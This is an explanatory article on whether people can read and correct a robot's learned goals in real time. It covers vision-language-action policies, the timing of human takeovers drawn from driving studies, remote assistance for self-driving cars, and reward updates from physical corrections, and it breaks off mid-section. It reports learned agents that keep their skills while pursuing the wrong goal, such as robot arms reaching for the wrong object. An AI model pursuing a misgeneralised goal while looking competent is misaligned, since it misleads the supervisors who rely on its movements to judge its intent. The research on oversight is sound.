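# Human oversight of robots in real time: can people read and correct a robot's learned goals while it acts?

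## The robot, its learned goal and the person watching

Human oversight of a robot means that a person, called the supervisor here and the "operator" in many sources, watches the robot work and can step in when it goes wrong. Supervisors of older industrial robots knew the robot's goals because an engineer had written them down as coordinates and conditions. A growing number of robots learn from recorded examples instead, and nobody writes down their goals. The supervisor of such a robot has to work out which goal it is pursuing and, if the goal is wrong, change it, often within seconds.

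Suppose the owner of a one-armed kitchen robot tells it to clear the table and put the dishes in the sink. In the demonstrations it learned from, the dirty plate was always at the left edge of the table. This evening the plate is nearer the middle and a phone is at the left edge, and the arm starts moving smoothly towards the phone.

Robots that do this sort of work already exist. In *HomeBody*, Huh, Gu and colleagues (2026) had a humanoid robot tidy a kitchen for which it had no training data. It gathered coffee bags on the kitchen island and threw away cartons of spoiled milk and juice.

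### From camera image to movement

A robot's policy is the trained program that turns what the robot senses into what it does. Much current research concerns vision-language-action models (VLAs), which are policies that build on a large pretrained model and turn camera images and a verbal instruction into movements. *VLAFlow* (2026) describes a common design with two parts. A vision-language model processes the images and instruction together, and a second network, the action expert, computes the movement from that model's output without processing the images again.

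The output is usually an action chunk, a short run of movements that the policy chooses all at once and the robot then carries out before the policy processes new observations. The review *Vision Language Action (VLA) Models for Unmanned Aerial Robotics and Bimanual Manipulation* (2026) explains that a pass through a large model is slow, and that computing several control steps in each pass still lets the robot move at a high frequency. *ScaleVLA* (2026) describes a model that outputs chunks of 16 steps on LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated manipulation tasks.

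Many VLAs produce a chunk by starting from random numbers and adjusting them in a few small steps:

A ← A + δ·v

Here A is the unfinished chunk, δ is the step size and v is the direction of change that the network computes from the images and the instruction. *Seeing Is Not Reaching* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that the starting noise does not depend on the instruction, so the instruction can affect the movement only through v. The program has no line containing "the plate" that the owner could look up. The choice between plate and phone is determined somewhere in the computation of v.

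### Where a learned goal can sit

A learned goal representation is whatever inside a trained robot determines which outcome it pursues. It can take four forms, some much easier for a person to inspect than others.

In some robots, the learned goal consists of reward weights. The robot scores possible movements with a formula, say w₁ × (dishes in the sink) − w₂ × (spills) − w₃ × (contact with electronics), and carries out the movement with the highest score. If w₃ is close to zero, the formula barely penalizes touching a phone. *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing* (Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald, 2026) describes a line of research in which the robot treats each physical correction by a person as evidence about these weights.

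The goal can also be text that a person can read. Huh and colleagues describe a common three-layer design for humanoids, in which a vision-language model interprets the scene and the request, a vision-language-action model (VLA) produces commands, and a controller executes the motion. The top layer can pass its goal down as a sentence. Some VLAs also write a reasoning trace, a few words on the scene and the next step, before they act.

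Other policies generate a predicted image of the scene they are meant to bring about, then compute movements that lead there. An owner shown an image of a phone in the sink would understand what the robot was about to do. Related models are already used to predict failures. *No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026), a survey of roughly 150 methods for judging robot behaviour, mentions a robot fleet that does this with visual world models, which are networks that predict how a scene will develop.

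In most VLAs, though, the goal is a pattern of internal activations, the numbers that the network computes on the way from image to movement. Chen, Hou and colleagues (2026) showed this in *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories*, using π0.5, a VLA from Physical Intelligence. They replaced the internal state that feeds the model's action expert with the state from a different task, without changing the scene or the instruction. The arm ended nearer to the other task's object in 109 of 200 runs, compared with none of 200 control runs. These activations evidently carry much of the goal, and a supervisor can't read them by eye.

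### A wrong goal or a clumsy movement

A robot that is meant to pick up the plate can fail because it is pursuing the phone instead, or because it is pursuing the plate but fumbles. The distinction comes from work on reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on a video game in which a coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level. When they put the coin elsewhere, the agent still avoided obstacles competently, but it ran to the end and generally ignored the coin. This is goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent under unfamiliar conditions keeps its capabilities but pursues the wrong goal. In a capability failure, the agent does nothing sensible. Their formal test compares how well two models explain the agent's path, one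 that assumes the agent is pursuing some reward and one that assumes a mechanism without any goal. If the first fits better and the intended reward is still low, the goal has misgeneralised. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels helped greatly. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) defines the term more broadly to cover any learning system, including VLAs, which learn largely by imitation. It also requires the system to be capable of the intended task. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) warns that greater competence does not solve the problem, since a system that plans better may only pursue the wrong goal more effectively.

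The kitchen example follows a documented pattern. Zhang and colleagues tested six VLAs in simulation by swapping the positions of the requested object and another object, then recording where the gripper first closed. Five almost always closed the gripper where the requested object had stood in training, even though the other object was now there. The sixth, π0.5, usually did the same but reached the right object in 42 of 200 runs.

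Such errors are hard to spot because the robot's movements usually stay coherent. Chen and colleagues altered scenes and instructions and sorted 381 runs of π0.5 by what the arm then did. In 69% it followed a behaviour familiar from training, in 27% it met or nearly met the changed request, and in only 4% did its movement fall apart. They designed the changes to provoke failure, so these figures are not error rates for ordinary use, but they do suggest that a supervisor who waits for visible breakdown will miss most wrong goals. The arm can also respond to its surroundings while pursuing the wrong goal. In nine runs Chen and colleagues both swapped the objects and shifted them by 10 cm, and each time the arm tracked the wrong object to its new position. An owner who slid the phone aside might see the hand follow it and conclude that the robot was paying close attention.

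A robot's success in familiar surroundings is also weak evidence about its goal. *LangForce* (2026) reports that a VLA given camera images but no instruction succeeded in 44.6% of trials across 24 simulated tasks, compared with 47.8% for the version given instructions. In *LIBERO-PRO* (2025), a policy still picked up a bottle of salad dressing when the instruction was a string of random letters, and it grasped at the air when the bottle was gone.

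How often a failure comes from the goal rather than the execution depends on the policy and the task. *APT* (2026) traces all 20 failures of π0.5 in a test of chained tasks to a misapplied instruction. In 12 of them the arm performed the wrong subtask or switched at the wrong moment, and in the other 8 it got the target wrong. *Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models on SO-101* (2026) finds that even policies that interpret the scene fairly well often execute unstably, for example by letting objects slip or repeating a movement endlessly. For *How VLAs (Really) Work In Open-World Environments* (2026), experts reviewed videos to find the cause of each error, and the resulting ten categories distinguish confusing two objects from failing to grasp one. The experts could take their time over recordings, whereas a supervisor has to make this distinction while the arm is moving.

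### Why the first seconds tell so little

Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, also use clearing a table as their running example. They model the observer as someone who applies Bayes' rule:

P(goal | movement so far) ∝ P(movement so far | goal) × P(goal)

When two objects are close together, a direct reach for one begins almost exactly like a direct reach for the other. The first term on the right is then about equal for both, so the observer relies on the second, which is what they expected beforehand. The owner has just asked for the dishes and expects the arm to go for the plate, so an ambiguous movement will tend to look correct.

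Dragan and Srinivasa distinguish two properties that designers had often treated as one. A movement is predictable if it matches what an observer who knows the goal would expect, and legible if an observer who does not know the goal can quickly infer it from the movement. The direct reach is predictable, but a legible reach would swing wide of the phone to make it obvious that the plate is the target.

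Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Legible Shared Autonomy*, measured the difference with 20 people who steered a dot on a screen together with a program. The program guessed which of two neighbouring targets the person wanted and helped steer towards it. The experimenters paused the dot halfway and asked which target the program had inferred. With direct motion, people answered correctly in 54 of 100 trials, barely above chance, and with two strengths of legible motion, in 96 and 99. On a real arm, legible motion made the task 12% longer. Liu and colleagues did not test a program that was confident about the wrong target, which is the case a supervisor most needs to catch. A supervisor also can't count on legible motion from a VLA, because imitation training rewards resemblance to the demonstrations, not clarity about the target.

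Clumsiness also makes the robot's goal harder to read. If the arm drifts left of the plate, it may be heading for the phone or steering badly. *Sight* (2026) describes policies whose successive action chunks approach different candidate objects, which an onlooker could easily mistake for unsteady control. The two faults need different corrections. A nudge may fix a poor reach for the plate, but if the goal is the phone, the next chunk can move the arm back toward it.

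### What the supervisor has to keep in mind

Watching a robot takes attention and working memory, the small store in which people hold the information they are currently using, such as the instruction they gave and where the arm was a second ago. Cognitive load, or mental workload, is the share of a person's limited attention and working memory that a task takes up. Researchers estimate it with questionnaires and physiological signals, among other means. Cognitive load limits fan-out, the number of robots one person can supervise without their performance suffering.

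This effort gives the person situation awareness. Harutyunyan, Manohar and colleagues, in *Cognitive Telepresence in Human-Robot Interactions*, quote Mica Endsley's 1988 definition, which has three levels: perceiving the things around you, comprehending what they mean, and projecting what will happen to them in the near future. In the kitchen, the owner sees the arm, the plate and the phone (perception), realises that the arm is going for the phone (comprehension), and foresees the phone under water (projection). Someone can easily have the first level without the other two.

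### Stopping, taking over and correcting

An owner who understands what is happening can, among other options, stop the robot. This prevents the immediate harm but doesn't change the robot's goal, so the arm may well reach for the phone again after a restart.

In a takeover, the person operates the robot by remote control to carry the plate to the sink. Wan and colleagues distinguish human-gated systems, in which the person decides when to take over, from robot-gated ones, in which a learned check triggers a request for help. In both, recorded takeovers can serve as training data, so a takeover may improve the policy later, but it does not change the robot's current goal.

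Correcting the goal means changing the learned goal representation so that the robot itself turns to the plate and carries on. *FIT-MAC* (2026) shows simulated cases of this in which software takes the person's place. The software detects that the arm is approaching the wrong object and corrects the target, and the arm changes course. Remote assistance for self-driving vehicles is related, since a distant person gives advice while the vehicle keeps control of the driving.

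Harutyunyan and colleagues made the case for correction in 2012. Manual control of a complex robot, they argued, can cost the user extreme time and effort. Their example is a robot in a damaged nuclear plant that does not recognise a hazard. An operator can steer it by hand whenever it comes near, or mark the hazard once on the robot's map and let it find its own way round. They gave the name cognitive telepresence to "the user's comprehension of and control over the robot's cognition", by which they meant its model of the world, its goal, its planned actions and the algorithms behind them. They also built time into the measure:

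Comprehension = (1/τ) ∫₀^τ E[X(t)] dt

X(t) is how closely the robot's actual internal model matches what the user thinks it is, from 0 to 1, t seconds after the model last changed. E denotes the average, and τ is the time within which the user must respond. A display that takes people a minute to understand fully scores badly if they have five seconds to respond. A parallel formula measures control, counting time from when the user decides to make a change.

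Twenty people then used one of five interfaces to direct a simulated robot that cleared land mines. All of them correctly answered every question about the surroundings, such as whether an object was a rock or a mine. When asked how the robot had classified the object, people with the barest interface were mostly wrong, while people with the two fullest ones were almost always right. So people can understand the scene without knowing how the robot interprets it. The groups were tiny, and because the simulation paused during each question, the results are little evidence of how people would perform under time pressure. The robot also stored its world model as an explicit list of labelled objects, which guaranteed that the display was accurate and that edits to the list took effect. With a VLA, there is no guarantee that a display is accurate or that an edit takes effect.

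### Four conditions for oversight

For the owner to save the phone by correcting the robot's goal, four conditions have to hold together.

1. The readout is true. What the interface presents as the goal must be what drives the arm. When Zhang and colleagues moved an object, the attention that π0.5 linked to the object's name followed it to the new position, while the arm still mostly went to the old one. A display of that attention would have highlighted the plate as the hand closed on the phone.

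2. The person can grasp it in time. The readout has to make sense to someone with other things on their mind, early enough for them to act before the harm occurs.

3. The person notices the error. They have to be looking, and they have to compare what they see with what they wanted, even after many evenings on which nothing went wrong.

4. The correction changes what the robot does. In the transplant experiment by Chen and colleagues, the new internal state drew the arm towards the other object in about half the runs, but the arm never completed the other task, perhaps in part because the transplant also cut the action expert off from an up-to-date view of the scene.

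## How many seconds the person needs and how many the robot leaves

Even a perfect correction is useless once the phone is under water. Real-time oversight can work only if

s₁ + n + u + d + a + s₂ + r < H

where H is the time from the first visible sign of the wrong goal until harm that nobody can undo. The picture takes s₁ to reach the supervisor, who then needs n to notice that something is off, u to understand it, d to decide what to do and a to enter the command. The command takes s₂ to travel back, and the robot takes r to respond. For an owner standing in the kitchen, s₁ and s₂ are practically zero.

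Suppose the arm needs three seconds to reach the phone and four more to carry it to the sink. Grasping the phone does no damage, so the harm comes after seven seconds. For the first 1.5 seconds, the arm could equally be reaching for the plate, so H is 5.5 seconds. If a full wine glass stood in the phone's place, the harm could come on contact, and H would be only 1.5 seconds. The robot's response time uses up part of H. At 20 steps a second, a policy that has just begun a 16-step action chunk can carry on for up to 0.8 seconds.

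### How long drivers take to step in

Many studies have timed how long drivers take to respond when a self-driving car needs them to take over. They usually measure takeover time, which runs from an alert or a visible hazard to the driver's first braking, steering or button press. Takeover time therefore includes n, u, d and the beginning of a. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, collected 520 mean takeover times from 129 studies. These means ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with an average of 2.72. The average was 2.25 seconds in the most urgent situations and 3.95 in the least urgent.

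Drivers' takeover times depend partly on what they are doing and how the car alerts them. Holding a device added 1.33 seconds on average. Drivers responded 1.41 seconds faster to alerts by sound or vibration than to purely visual ones, though few studies made that comparison. They were also one second faster the second time they had to take over in an experiment. An owner who is scrolling on a tablet, gets no audible alert and has never seen the robot go wrong is on the slower side of all three comparisons, and any lapse of attention would add to the delay.

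Averages are a poor basis for a safety margin because some drivers take much longer than average to take back control. Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, cite a range of 1.9 to 25.7 seconds in non-critical situations. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, reviewed 100 articles and found recommendations of between 5 and 15 seconds. In the experiments behind those recommendations, drivers took 2.65 seconds on average, and the recommended time left them another 6.00 seconds. Researchers often allow distracted drivers seven seconds, but drivers given that long in one reviewed experiment still had low situation awareness. More time is not always better, because drivers may mistake a very early request for a false alarm.

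The extra seconds matter because the danger can keep growing after the driver touches the controls. Wang and Zhou analysed 6,206 takeovers on real roads. In 2,031 of them, the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the driving assistance switched off. In 78.5% of those cases, the time to collision (the gap divided by the closing speed) fell lower in the five seconds after the switch-off than in the five seconds before. The median conflict took about 2.1 seconds to resolve.

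A quick takeover may still be unsafe. The undated *Systematic review and meta-analysis of take-over time from automated driving*, which covers 51 studies, links shorter takeover times to harsher manoeuvres and moderately more crashes. It also associates urgent requests with longer takeover times, whereas Zhang and colleagues found that urgency shortened them, so the effect of urgency is unsettled.

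A takeover time of 2.7 seconds looks optimistic for someone supervising a robot. A driver who sees stationary traffic ahead already knows what is wrong and roughly what to do, but a supervisor has to infer the robot's goal from its movement and then work out a correction. Drivers on the road may, however, be quicker than simulator studies imply. Only five of the 129 studies used a real car, and Liang and colleagues calculated an average of 1.14 seconds from 1,143 takeovers that four manufacturers had reported.

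### Reading a trace that keeps changing

Some VLAs write down their next step, but they can replace the text faster than a supervisor can read it. *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* (Trinh, Azam and colleagues, 2026) includes a reasoning trace that DeepThinkVLA wrote before turning on a stove in simulation. The 52-word trace describes where the stove, its knob and the arm are, and ends with the conclusion that the arm should turn the knob. Someone who reads 238 words a minute would need about 13 seconds to read it. DeepThinkVLA writes a new trace every ten simulation steps. If the robot runs at 20 steps a second, that is every half second, so the trace would be replaced about 26 times before the person finished reading it.

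Both rates are assumptions, but the conclusion holds even if they change a lot. If the person read twice as fast and the robot were a quarter as fast, the person would still need about 6.5 seconds to read a trace that stays on the screen for two. A real robot might also have to pause while it writes, which would keep each trace on the screen for longer.

Supervisors don't need to read every word, because successive traces are likely to repeat much of their text and a wrong goal may differ from the right one by a single noun. To mislead the policy, Trinh and colleagues replaced only the names of objects, for example "stove" with "cream cheese". A display that showed only the target's name would take a fraction of a second to read.

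Writing is slower than reading. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, give the example of an advanced typist who types 120 words a minute, or ten keystrokes a second. At that speed, retyping the whole trace would take 26 seconds. Typing the five letters of "stove" would take half a second, and by then the next trace is due. An edit therefore has to persist when the policy rewrites its text. In the experiments, software avoided this problem by inserting a correct trace at every rewrite, which restored much of the success lost to a wrong instruction.

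Zheng and Meister use the typist to estimate how fast people turn information into action. Meister told The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, that what such a typist types in the next second could be any of about 1,000 different strings of letters. Picking one of 1,000 equally likely strings takes about 10 yes-or-no choices (log₂ 1,000), so the rate is about 10 bits a second. Zheng and Meister's survey found similar rates for movement, perception and memory, according to *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026). The measure counts only distinctions that change the outcome of the task, such as pressing one key instead of another.

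*Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) reports an objection from Sauerbrei and Pruszynski, who think the limit holds for deliberate thought but not for the unconscious control of movement. Sauerbrei accepts the result for conscious tasks, and Case Western Reserve University's *Med's Britton Sauerbrei examines a new study* (2025) quotes him calling it "airtight". Reading, choosing and typing take deliberate thought, but catching a sliding glass does not, so a supervisor may be able to correct a robot faster by moving its arm by hand than by typing. Speech may also be faster than typing, since *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* gives a rate of about 39 bits a second across 17 languages.

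### When the supervisor is far away

Signal delays matter when the supervisor is in another building or country. In February 2026 the US senator Edward Markey asked seven companies that operate self-driving vehicles about the people who assist them remotely. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, his office's report, gives average one-way delays from 100 milliseconds to at least 300. Waymo gave medians of 150 milliseconds for its US centres and 250 for those in the Philippines. At Motional, information took 300 milliseconds to reach the person and 80 to return. The longest worst-case delays were 333 milliseconds at Zoox and 500 at May Mobility. Aurora and Tesla supplied no delay figures.

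Markey's office cites 2019 work by Neumeier and colleagues as evidence that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, but it found no research or federal standard that sets a limit for remote assistance. A remote driver steers continuously in response to a delayed picture. At 17 miles per hour (7.6 metres a second), a picture delayed by 300 milliseconds shows the car 2.3 metres behind its true position. A remote assistant gives advice once, so the delay adds only a few tenths of a second to a human response that takes far longer.

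The companies' letters describe systems that keep people out of urgent decisions. Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, writes that a truck must remain safe even if nobody answers its request, for example by pulling off the freeway. Waymo writes that its cars receive advice within "a matter of seconds" of requesting it, on average, and that they keep driving in the meantime and usually resolve the question themselves. It adds that it did not design these requests to help avoid collisions. Tesla lets its staff drive a car remotely as a last resort, but they can take control only at 2 miles per hour or less and cannot exceed 10.

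All the companies also claimed that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey doubts this, because a Waymo car illegally passed a stopped school bus after a remote agent gave it incorrect information.

A collision in Santa Monica, California, on 23 January 2026 shows how little time there can be to intervene. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) is a preliminary account by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB). An empty Waymo car was travelling at 17 miles per hour near a school when a nine-year-old crossed quickly between vehicles queuing in the opposite lane. The car braked but hit the child, then stopped almost immediately. The child reported minor injuries. After the collision, a remote agent in Michigan called the emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb.

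The NTSB does not record any involvement by the agent before the impact, and Waymo's system is a type that does not rely on a person to take over. A remote person could not have been expected to help anyway. At 17 miles per hour, a car covers ten metres in 1.3 seconds. In the most urgent simulated takeovers, the average driver needed 2.25 seconds to begin to respond, even without any signal delay.

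### Why it is quicker to stop a robot than to correct it

To stop a robot, a supervisor only has to judge that something is wrong, but to correct its goal they have to work out which goal it is pursuing, choose the right one and express it in a form the robot can use. The rate of 10 bits a second gives a rough lower bound on the extra time this takes. Choosing whether to stop the robot takes one bit, or a tenth of a second, while choosing one of 32 objects and one of 32 places to put it takes ten bits, or one second. Both figures leave out u, the time to understand what the robot is doing, which probably accounts for more of the difference.

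A needless stop usually wastes only a few seconds, so the owner can press the button on a mere suspicion, whereas a hasty correction may send the arm to another wrong object. A stop button that overrides the policy at a lower level of control also works regardless of how the policy would have interpreted an instruction. If a robot can safely stand still, it makes sense to stop it first and correct it afterwards, because the person can then take as long as they need.

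Standing still is unsafe in some places. Waymo's letter describes a tool for a car that has stopped in the lane next to the shoulder of a fast road. A specially trained agent can prompt the car to move onto the shoulder at 2 miles per hour, though by February 2026 Waymo had used the tool only in training.

For a robot that walks on two legs the difficulty is greater, since it stays upright by constantly adjusting the forces under its feet. If the stop button cuts the power to its motors, it falls, possibly onto the person who pressed the button. If its joints lock in mid-stride, it may topple anyway. A simple model treats the robot as a pendulum standing on its end:

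θ(t) ≈ θ₀ cosh(t/τ), with τ = √(h/g)

Here θ₀ is the angle at which the robot leans when balancing stops, h is the height of its centre of mass and g is the acceleration due to gravity. If h is one metre, τ is 0.32 seconds, and a lean of 2 degrees grows to 15 in about 0.9 seconds. No supervisor could take over the balancing by hand in that time, so the stop command has to start a manoeuvre such as planting both feet or kneeling down. The manoeuvre lengthens r, and it works only if the robot's balance control is still sound.

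## Correcting a learned reward by pushing, showing and explaining

A person can push a robot's arm aside faster than they can type a correction, but on many robots a push doesn't change the goal. Arms that work close to people commonly use impedance control, which makes the arm behave as if a spring tied it to its planned path. The arm yields when pushed and returns to that path when released, so a person who wants a different path has to keep pushing until the task is over.

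A robot whose goal is an explicit list of weights can treat the push as evidence that the weights are wrong, change them and plan the rest of the movement again. Suppose the kitchen arm has picked up the right plate this time but carries it so high that it would break if it slipped. The robot gives each possible path a cost (a reward with the sign reversed) and follows the cheapest:

cost = w₁ × path length + w₂ × height above the table

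The reward's features are path length, with a weight of 1.0, and height, with a weight of 0.0. Because height has no effect on the reward, the arm takes the shortest path, which happens to run high above the table.

### From a push to new weights

In *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction* (2017), Bajcsy, O'Malley and colleagues showed how a robot can compute new weights while the person is still pushing. The robot first estimates the path the person wants, ξ_H. It starts from its planned path, ξ_R, shifts the point where the person is pushing, and bends the neighbouring stretches smoothly along with it.

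The method assumes that people are more likely to push towards a path if it costs little under the weights they have in mind and takes little effort to reach:

P(ξ_H | ξ_R, w) ∝ exp(−w·Φ(ξ_H) − λ‖ξ_H − ξ_R‖²)

Φ(ξ) is the list of feature totals along a path, and λ sets how strongly people avoid effort. To get an exact probability, the robot would have to add up the right-hand side over every path the person could have wanted, which takes too long. Bajcsy and colleagues approximate that sum from the planned path alone. The key quantity is then the difference in feature totals between the two paths, ΔΦ = Φ(ξ_H) − Φ(ξ_R).

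The robot also assumes that the right weights are probably close to its present ones. The most probable new weights are those that maximise

−w·ΔΦ − ‖w − w_old‖² / 2α

The effort term has dropped out because it does not depend on w. Setting the derivative to zero gives the update, in which α acts as a step size:

w_new = w_old − α ΔΦ

If the owner presses the arm down, the height total falls by 2.0. The lower path is less direct, so its length grows by 0.5. With a step size of 0.1, the new weights are

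(1.0, 0.0) − 0.1 × (+0.5, −2.0) = (0.95, 0.2)

The learned reward now penalizes height, as the owner wanted. The weight on path length has also dropped, although the owner had no complaint about it.

One update is not enough to keep the arm low. The low path scores worse than the high one by 0.5w₁ − 2w₂, which is 0.075 with the new weights. A second identical update brings the weights to (0.90, 0.4) and the difference to −0.35, so the arm then chooses the low path without help. A larger step size would make one update enough but would also enlarge every mistake. In practice, the robot repeats the update at each time step while the hand is on the arm.

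Ten people tried the method on an arm that carried a cup for 15 seconds at a time and either tilted it, held it too high or passed over a laptop. They used less force and spent less time pushing when the robot learned than when it used ordinary impedance control. On a seven-point scale, they rated how well the robot understood them at 5.1 with learning and 1.7 without. They did not find it more predictable (4.7 with learning, 4.9 without), and one participant said that a hard push sometimes seemed to make the robot "fall into another mode". All of them had watched the desired movement beforehand, so the experiment shows that people can convey a correction they already know, which is easier than noticing the fault in time.

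With this method, the owner has to keep the desired path in mind and judge after each push whether the weights have changed enough. The robot doesn't display the weights, but the owner can feel some of their effect while pushing. Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Interaction as Communication*, explain that their robot always replans from the start of the movement, not from where the person has dragged the arm. The person therefore keeps feeling a pull towards the robot's current planned path, and can stop pushing when the pull fades.

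### What the robot learns by accident

With only two features, the lower weight on path length hardly matters, because the ratio between the weights determines which path the robot chooses. Side effects matter more with three features. Suppose the robot also has a weight of 0.5 on tilt, to keep the gravy on the plate. When the owner presses the arm down, the plate tips and the tilt total rises by 1.5. The update lowers the tilt weight to 0.35, and the robot will carry the plate less carefully for the rest of the trip. Unlike a spoken correction, which can name the feature it concerns, a push usually changes several at once.

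In 2018 the same researchers proposed updating only the feature that the push had changed most, because real users do not isolate exactly what they want to change, according to their abstract, reprinted in the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Anca Dragan Teaches Robots How to Behave* (2018). In the example, height changed by 2.0, tilt by 1.5 and length by 0.5, so the robot updates height alone, and the weights for length, height and tilt become (1.0, 0.2, 0.5). The rule fails when the side effect is larger than the intended one. If the owner presses more gently and lowers the height total by only 1.2, but tips the plate just as much, the robot updates tilt instead of height.

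Losey and colleagues tried the rule on a simulated person who wanted a cup lower but tended to pull it towards their own body. The simulated person corrected the robot for 3.56 time steps on average, compared with 5.24 when each push updated all the weights. Twelve people then corrected a real robot arm. When both the cup's angle and its height were wrong, updating one weight at a time brought the final weights closer to the right ones. When only the height was wrong, the rule kept the cup's angle closer to ideal than updating all the weights did, but left the height further off. In both tasks, the rule reduced the number of updates in the wrong direction, but people did not spend significantly less time correcting the arm or use significantly less force.

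The participants knew which features the robot had and which rule it used. To push as skilfully, an owner would have to remember the features and avoid disturbing any they didn't mean to correct.

### Preferences that no feature covers

Both update rules assume that the robot has a feature for whatever bothers the person. Suppose it has none for distance to electronics, and the owner shoves the arm sideways to keep a dripping plate from passing over a phone. The path grows by 0.8 and happens to lose 0.3 in height, so the weights on length and height move from (1.0, 0.0) to (0.92, 0.03). The robot now penalizes long paths less and height slightly more, but it has learned nothing about the phone.

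Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, have the robot estimate how well its known features explain the push. The worse the explanation, the less it learns. In simplified form, a confidence c between 0 and 1 shrinks the step:

w_new = w_old − c α ΔΦ

If c is 0.1, the weights move only to (0.992, 0.003). *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces*, a 2018 forerunner, proposes judging a push by its effort. If an easier push would have changed the features by the same amount, the person probably meant something else. The owner could have lowered the plate by 0.3 with a light press but shoved it hard to the side, so confidence should be low.

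Discounting the push protects the weights that were already right, but the arm still heads over the phone once the owner lets go. The owner cannot easily tell a robot that has discounted the push from one that never learns from pushes. They may well push harder, which could lower the robot's confidence further, because the known features explain a harder push even less well.

### When one push makes sense only with the next

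Some corrections take several pushes, and an early push can temporarily make things worse. In *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections*, Li, Canberk and colleagues (2021) had two robot arms carry a full grocery bag towards the wrong container. People could push only one arm at a time, so pushing one towards the right container squeezed or stretched the bag, and they then had to move the other to restore its shape. A robot that interprets the first push on its own infers that the bag's shape does not matter.

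Their method scores the whole series of pushes under each candidate reward. It adds up how good the path was after every push, giving older pushes less weight, and subtracts the person's effort. It then compares this total with the best total any series of the same length could have achieved under that reward. The robot computes these best totals before the task begins, so it has little to compute while the person is pushing.

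Nine people corrected the arms in five attempts each. The robot had to pick the right reward from three candidates, so guessing would succeed a third of the time.

| How the robot interpreted the pushes | Correct reward identified |
|---|---|
| As one series | 82% |
| Each push separately | 31% |
| Only the finished path | 53% |

Another drawback of using only the finished path is that the robot learns nothing until the task is over, much as with a recorded takeover. In a simpler browser task with one simulated robot, the finished path was about as informative as the series.

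Li and colleagues assigned the goal to each participant and demonstrated it, and the right answer was always among the three candidates. The percentages therefore measure how well the robot interprets pushes from someone who knows exactly what to teach. An owner at home would have to work out the goal alone and keep track of which faults they had fixed or caused.

### When people correct a robot and when they let it carry on

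Learning methods treat a push as a sign that the robot was wrong, and some also treat the absence of a push as approval. Both inferences depend on how good people expect the robot to be. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback*, asked 60 people to supervise an arm through 64 attempts to put a coloured shape into the matching hole. The arm was on course to succeed in 75% of the attempts for half of the participants and in 25% for the other half. They believed the robot was learning from them, but it was following fixed plans.

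People failed to correct 11.3% of the poor robot's impending failures, or about five of 48, compared with 2.8% for the good robot. The researchers had expected the reverse, thinking people would trust the better robot and let more of its errors pass. People also needlessly corrected 9.8% of the good robot's sound attempts, against 2.0% for the poor one. Wang and colleagues suggest that people hold a competent robot to a higher standard and give an incompetent one the benefit of the doubt. If so, a robot that takes a lack of correction as approval would be most misled when it performs badly.

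Legible motion, which reveals the target early, did not make people noticeably better at predicting whether an attempt would succeed. Liu and colleagues found a large benefit, but they asked people to guess halfway through the movement, whereas people in the 2025 experiment could wait. With legible motion, they corrected the good robot when 16% of its path remained and the poor one when only 4% remained. By then, almost any movement reveals its target. In half of the failures, the robot got near the right target but missed the holes, and seeing the general direction early does little to help people predict those. With only ten people in each group, the experiment could also have been too small to detect a modest benefit.

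Waiting to correct a robot leaves less time for the correction. People corrected the good robot after 13.6 seconds on average and the poor one after 14.8. At a steady speed, the good robot would then have finished its path in about 2.6 seconds and the poor one in about 0.7. Correcting this late is harmless with a plastic shape, but it would often be too late with a wine glass.

### Showing the whole movement

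A person can also guide the arm through the whole task instead of nudging it, and the robot infers the weights from that demonstration. But people cannot always show what they mean. *I Know What You Meant* (Jonnavittula and Losey, 2020) gives the example of a user who steers an arm with a joystick and tries to keep a cup of coffee upright, but cannot help spilling most of it. A robot that takes this demonstration literally could infer that the user wants the coffee spilled.

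The answer depends on what else the robot assumes they could have shown. The usual model is

P(movement | goal) = exp(β × score of the movement) / Σ exp(β × score of each alternative)

where β expresses how reliably people choose the better option. Take β = 5 and two equally likely goals, keeping the coffee in the cup and pouring it out. Each movement's score is the share of coffee kept or poured out, and the user spills 75%. If the robot assumes they could also have spilled 0, 25, 50 or 100%, it gives a probability of 92% to the goal of pouring it out. If it assumes the only alternative was to spill everything, it gives 78% to the goal of keeping it in. Jonnavittula and Losey prove that, in the worst case, a robot that overestimates the user's ability becomes certain of the wrong reward, while one that underestimates it learns nothing. The second mistake is usually safer.

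People's limited attention also affects demonstrations. Someone who concentrates on keeping a mug level may move it past a laptop at a different distance each time. The robot cannot tell from this whether the distance is unimportant or the person was not thinking about it.

### Asking about the missing feature

*Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) uses that variation to decide what the robot should ask about. The robot looks for features that vary more across demonstrations than they would if the person were controlling them. It then names the feature, for example by saying that it is uncertain how to handle the distance to the laptop, and requests new demonstrations. When it learns from these, it gives more weight to the named feature because it assumes the person was now attending to it.

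Twelve people guided a real robot arm that carried a mug. Depending on the condition, the robot asked for demonstrations without comment, first performed the movement it had learned (a rollout), or named the feature. Everyone knew the four objectives, which were to keep the mug level, keep it low, and keep the arm away from the laptop and from people. The researchers measured how much the new demonstrations improved the learned reward, on a scale where 1 is the full range between the worst and best test movements.

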